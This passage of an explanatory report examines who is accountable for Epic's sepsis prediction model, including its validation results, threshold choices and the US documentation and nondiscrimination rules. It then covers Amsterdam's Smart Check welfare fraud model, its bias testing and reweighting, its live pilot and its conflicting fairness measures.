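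Results at some other hospitals differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, reports that the first version's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned model that addressed the earlier methodological problems and let each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment.

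| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures. Most flagged patients still did not develop sepsis.

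Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the other 70, so it gave a usable warning in 42 of every 100 cases.

The AUC also depends on what the evaluator counts. The figures in the table treat each hospital stay as one case. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every score the model produced during a stay, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Both figures are correct, but the per-stay figure suits a hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist, while the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse responding to each alert experiences. Staff at the four systems would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

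### What each party controlled

Epic chose the training data, the inputs and the definition of sepsis. It built the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals could not change those choices, although Epic said customers could see the model's formula and inputs. A hospital with its own data scientists might have noticed antibiotic orders among the inputs and asked about them, but most hospitals have few data scientists. The definition of sepsis, which used billing codes, was therefore Epic's responsibility, and a careful developer would have checked those codes against patients' clinical records before release.

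The hospitals controlled the alert threshold. With the new version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients at Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms at Michigan's. Epic can recommend a range, but a hospital needs local results to choose a threshold within it.

Hospitals also know their patients and staff better than Epic does. The new model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where patients tend to be sicker and more often develop sepsis after admission. Each hospital decides who receives an alert and what that person must do. It can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the workload but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. It can also have a nurse examine each flagged patient before anyone calls a doctor.

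Either Epic or the hospital could validate the model locally by comparing its scores with what happened to the hospital's own patients. The hospital has the records, while Epic has the expertise and could run the same comparison for all its customers if they shared their data. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them.

A small hospital with 1,000 stays a year and a 4% sepsis rate has only 40 sepsis cases a year on which to judge the model. If the model catches 24 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The hospital would need several years of data, or results from similar hospitals, to know whether the model was good enough.

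### Risks that fell between them

Some of the risks, such as the missing blood counts, depended on both parties, and neither had a clear duty to deal with them. Epic knew that early scores were unreliable without a count, and each hospital controlled how quickly its laboratory produced one. Epic could have met its responsibility by issuing the warning, and a hospital could have followed the advice exactly, but nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis patients would still have had no reliable score in time.

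Continued use of the old version was another risk that Epic and the hospitals shared, because Epic had built a replacement but the hospitals had to decide whether to install it. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A hospital that had never tested the original would have had little reason to switch quickly.

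Alerts can also distort later tests of the model. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the clinical definition of sepsis, which depends partly on those orders, and the model then looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found similar sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small at their four sites. Epic would not see this effect in its original training data, and a hospital would find it only if it checked for it.

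Nobody had to compare results across hospitals, and this was the most serious gap. A hospital with poor results might blame its own patients or staff rather than the model. Epic was best placed to see a pattern, but only if hospitals tested the model and reported back. A university team published the large test at Michigan three years after the model's release, though no law required it to.

### Who should answer for the gaps

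The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For the definition of sepsis, that was clearly Epic. If Epic needed 1,000 hours to check its billing codes and each of 731 hospitals needed 100 hours to find the same flaw, leaving the job to the hospitals would take 73 times as much work. For the threshold, it is the hospital, because it already has the patients and staff.

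Calabresi's test works less well for local validation. Epic could write the software for the comparison once, but each hospital would have to confirm which of its patients really had sepsis, so the cheapest arrangement requires work from both. Applying the test also requires someone to know what the precautions would cost and achieve. Before the Michigan study, a hospital could not have known whether validation would reveal a serious fault or take up a month of a data scientist's time without finding one.

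A second theory explains why such work goes undone. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Here the contributors included the clerks who entered billing codes, Epic's modellers, the hospital committee that approved the alerts, and the nurse who ignored an alert after twenty false ones. Each may have behaved reasonably. The theory is a good reason to be wary of blaming the nurse, whose mistake is the easiest to see, but it is not enough to determine who should have tested the model.

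Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care and strict liability for software producers. Clearer standards would have helped, for instance by requiring a hospital to test a model before relying on it. Strict liability fits this case less well, because it could make Epic pay when a hospital missed sepsis because it set the threshold too high. But it would give Epic a reason to find out which thresholds its customers use.

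Supply-chain accounts start from what each party can see. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that companies in an algorithmic supply chain often know little about anyone beyond their immediate suppliers and customers, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". Epic could not see what happened on a ward after an alert, and ward staff could not tell how three other health systems had coded their patients. On this view, the remedy is for the developer to give hospitals its test results and for hospitals to report failures back.

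This account fits the sepsis case best, because better information would have reduced every shared risk. Its weakness is that neither party has much incentive to supply it. Publishing poor results could reduce Epic's sales, and a hospital that reports missed cases may worry about lawsuits.

Some AI governance scholars therefore want policymakers to rely less on companies and institutions to manage risk alone. Deployers would still assess particular uses, since they know the setting, but they would not have to assess industry-wide risks. Outside experts and the people affected would help decide which harms matter and where to intervene, and governments would help pay for shared testing. The scholars argue partly that organisations tend to fit new duties into existing routines, and so filter out the information that regulators want them to find.

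The Michigan study supports this view because researchers outside Epic asked a question that the company's own evaluation had not answered. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, also supports it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human clinical review. In the pilot's first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. It had unusual power over them because it ran the pilot. A regulator may find it harder to get similar records from hundreds of hospitals.

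Duties still have to be assigned when outsiders do the testing, because someone has to give them access to data and act on what they find. A workable division would make each hospital responsible for having the model tested locally before it relies on the alerts. The developer would have to supply the testing tools, collect the results and warn every customer about a fault that appears at several sites. Small hospitals could pool their patient data through a university or public body.

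### The federal documentation rule

The federal government imposed some duties on developers after the Michigan study. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

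Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which ONC calls "source attributes". They include:

- who developed and funded the tool;
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- its training data;
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

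Developers must also analyse and reduce the tool's risks, including those to validity, fairness and safety. The rule has the same weakness as several state laws, because a developer with no results from outside data can simply state that the information is not available.

ONC is now removing both the documentation and the risk management requirements. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, the old duties remain in force. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes only 14. It still drops the AI requirements, although a large majority of commenters on that point opposed doing so.

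ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. That is a fair criticism of putting it on a clinician's screen, but clinicians treating patients were never its most likely readers. Nonalgorithmic points out that hospital purchasing and safety teams could use the information to decide whether to install a tool, and later to compare its performance with what the developer had promised.

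ONC also cited the cost to developers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the AI documentation. ONC could have reduced the burden by letting developers send one document to each hospital instead of building displays for clinicians.

The documentation rule probably would not have prevented the original failure. Epic said in 2021 that customers already had access to accuracy figures and information about training, yet many hospitals used the model without testing it. The rule would have helped hospitals ask good questions, but it did not require anyone to check the answers on local patients. After 28 December, hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably get it, but a small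 rural hospital that depends on one supplier has much less bargaining power.

### The nondiscrimination rule

The duty on hospitals still stands. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. Under a 2024 rule, these organisations must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI as well as simple scoring charts. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to do two things:

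- identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input;
- reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity but otherwise left the duties on decision support tools in place. *Nonalgorithmic* describes the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal minimum standard for the many tools that the FDA does not review as medical devices.

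The rule fits fairly well with what a hospital can control. A hospital need not redesign a model, but it can change a threshold, add a human check or stop using the tool. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

But the rule would have done little about the sepsis model's main fault, because a model that misses two thirds of cases in every group is dangerous but not discriminatory. Wong and colleagues checked the new version by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences in accuracy beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. A hospital could pass that check without knowing how many cases the model misses.

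The end of the documentation rule will also make the hospital's remaining duty harder to enforce. The government may consider whether the developer told the hospital about a risk of discrimination when it judges whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. From 28 December, certification will no longer require developers to supply that information, so a hospital that never asks for it may find it easier to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

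## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, an assessment carried out in full

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city was both developer and deployer, so it did not have to negotiate with a supplier for test results. It did nearly everything that guidance on AI risk recommends, tried the model on real applicants, and then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and published the findings with them in June 2025.

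### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit applications. According to *AI Debris* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article on Smart Check, gives a figure of nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

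### How the city built the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because people who are overpaid have to return the money. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

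The team chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could pick up any prejudice in their choices. The training data also differed from ordinary applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective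 judgement.

### Bias tests and reweighting

In 2022 the team ran the model on about a year of past applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The team then compared the share of each group that the model had wrongly flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

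The team also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern to the model's, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The model therefore learned a weaker link between a non-Western background and a faulty application. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

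The correction covered only nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

### Outside review and the Participation Council

*Researchworthiness*, the public entry on Smart Check in the city's Algorithm Register, lists a DPIA, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a quick scan. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Existing staff did much of the work, and nobody kept an exact account.

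The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, calls the council's input valuable, although the council mostly asked the city to end the experiment. After several meetings, the council advised in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. It also objected to particular inputs, such as year of birth.

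The city removed year of birth and some other inputs, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. But the council's view may be common among benefit recipients. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which benefit recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal barely changed their minds.

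### The live pilot

By the city's account, the pilot ran from April to August 2023. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The table shows which group was worse off at each stage, measured by the share of the group wrongly flagged:

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
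| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Little difference | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations than the caseworkers had, and that its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The city gave a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

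This disagreement is hard to settle because the sources differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. MIT Technology Review reports that they did. Lighthouse reports that the model replaced their screening, which would mean that both sides were comparing the pilot with earlier periods. Lighthouse's finding seems more likely because it fits a known design fault. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will usually flag too many ordinary applications.

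As with the exam-monitoring software, the rarer real problems are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. The team knew how its training data differed from ordinary applications, so it could have foreseen this, and a higher threshold would have reduced the share of wrong flags.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a gap of 22% between women and men would arise about one time in ten even if the model treated them alike. The result also depends on the investigators, who decide which flags were justified. If they were more lenient with women, the model would look more biased against women than it was.

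Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted about one more year to test and refine it. The city council backed his decision the following April.

### Whether the assessment worked

On a favourable reading, the assessment worked. The city had decided beforehand to judge the pilot on bias and on how the model performed compared with caseworkers, and it dropped the model when the results were poor. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam spent about half a million euros to learn that its model was not good enough, a small expense compared with years of wrongful investigations.

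Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was also a choice. Stopping returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Berkers is right that the city should hold caseworkers to the same standard. Still, it makes little sense to replace one biased process with another that is no more accurate.

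The case can also be read less favourably. The reweighted model had passed its tests before the pilot, and the data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. The team had expertise that many organisations lack, but it still did not predict which groups the model would wrongly flag in use. If the city had stopped assessing once its documents were complete, it would have adopted the model. A city in the same position after December 2027 would also have to carry out a FRIA, but that is also mainly a forecast made before first use.

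The city also did not answer the Participation Council's main objection. The council had asked whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all, and the city responded by changing the profile. In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) found that the DPIA relied on a general power to check whether people are entitled to welfare. The city conceded in the DPIA that the law describes this power only in outline.

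The city's documents also state that 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete. Bagchi asks why the city did not deal with that first. A simpler form, or help with completing it, might have prevented many of the errors that Smart Check was meant to detect, with much less risk of discrimination. A full assessment of necessity would have compared the model with these options as well as with the caseworkers.

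Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city, suggested instead trying to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Even that purpose would need an assessment. Another Amsterdam project, DIAfragma, searched for people who might qualify for support by reusing data the city had collected for other reasons, and officials recorded that they were still looking for a legal basis.

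Elected councillors had little chance to consider the purpose either, because they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Groot Wassink then stopped it over bias. If the results had been better, the city might well have adopted Smart Check without answering the people it was meant to screen. The city carefully tested whether this model was good enough, but assumed that it should use one.

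### Organisations that assess their own projects

Scholars had warned about self-assessment before Smart Check went live. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst argued that such assessments depend on the organisation's knowledge and good faith, while its incentives and habits push it towards doing the minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, argues that "impacts" are measures that assessors construct and that they can differ from the harms people suffer, so whoever runs the assessment has a large say in which harms count.

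The Smart Check case supports both arguments, although the city acted in good faith. The city chose which groups to test and did not include parents. When Lighthouse tested for parenthood, it found the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city also chose and paid Deloitte, while the two outside critics who opposed the project, the Participation Council and de Zwart, could only advise.

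Other Dutch cities did much less. Bagchi asked the ten largest for their assessments of fraud detection and risk profiling algorithms used since 2022, and could analyse documents from only four, covering eleven algorithms. Tilburg used algorithms covered by the request but had no impact assessments. Where a DPIA existed, it was often unclear what the data protection officer had advised. This evidence comes from a campaign group and covers few algorithms, but it suggests that Amsterdam's effort was exceptional.

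Reporters designed tests for Amsterdam's model without seeing applicants' records, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. This matters because self-assessment is usually defended on the grounds that nobody else has the knowledge or the data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how city staff ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back only totals for each group. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. But the arrangement let outsiders choose the questions, which is the part of self-assessment that most needs correcting.

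Auditors can also look for bias against groups that nobody thought to list. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a tool that searches for bias without demographic data. It applied the tool to an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 and that had contributed to indirect discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that few independent evaluations cover public-sector AI in actual use.

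### Paperwork in place of change

Amsterdam's assessment changed the project rather than becoming the kind of compliance exercise that Selbst also warned about. The city removed inputs after hearing from the Participation Council, reweighted the data after its bias test, and stopped after the pilot. It also hid the numerical score from staff because it expected a low score to make them less thorough. Staff saw only a yes or no and the main factors behind it.

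That last change shows why a city has to check whether its safeguards work. The factors were supposed to guide the investigation, but the city's evaluation found that staff did not use them that way. The display would have looked like a sound safeguard in an impact assessment.

The criticism applies better to other cities. Bagchi found that Dutch cities hardly ever test whether an algorithm achieves the goals they set for it. Groningen is an exception. Every year it reviews the algorithm it uses to find welfare recipients with too many assets, and it reported that 24% of the resulting changes to benefits came from the algorithm's signals. The city can use that figure and the number of people it investigated needlessly to judge each year whether to keep using the algorithm.

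Documents can be useful even when they do not change the project. Selbst thought a record of what organisations tested and decided would help policymakers learn, even if compliance was poor. Smart Check is a good example, because outsiders could reconstruct the failure only from the city's code, test results and internal reports. The public register is less helpful because its entry on Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, still contains pre-pilot claims that the model is fairer and more effective than current practice.

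### Fairness measures that conflict

The city had to choose one of several definitions of fairness, and they gave different answers. Lighthouse calculated four of them for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
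| False positive share: share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among those who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose the false positive share as its measure, reasoning that each group should carry an equal burden of wrongful investigations.

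Equalising that share would not have equalised the others. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have been 34% (13.7 ÷ 40.3), compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have been about a third more likely to face one.

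If the number of correct flags stayed the same, the change would also lower the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants from 33% to 28%. The gap with Dutch applicants would double, from 6 to 12 percentage points. Lighthouse found the same pattern in practice, with a much larger gap after the reweighting.

A more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in concluding that reducing it by one definition always increases it by another. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a narrower result in 2017. If two groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, an imperfect model cannot give both the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and rate of missed cases all at once. In Amsterdam, even the difference in how often that event occurred was uncertain, because it depended on investigators' judgement of which applications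 deserved a closer look.

Fairness is still worth measuring despite this conflict, because caseworkers face the same trade-offs, and without measurement nobody can see how they resolve them. It is better to choose the measure that fits the harm and defend that choice openly. Amsterdam was worried about investigating people who had done nothing wrong, so the false positive rate would arguably have suited its purpose better than the measure it chose.

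The choice is also partly political because it determines who bears the errors. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of audit urged the city's executive to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that a model is free of bias. The executive accepted this advice on 10 October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) and promised that high-risk algorithms would be submitted to it for approval. The discussion with the council was due in the first half of 2024, but by then Groot Wassink had already stopped Smart Check for lack of certainty.
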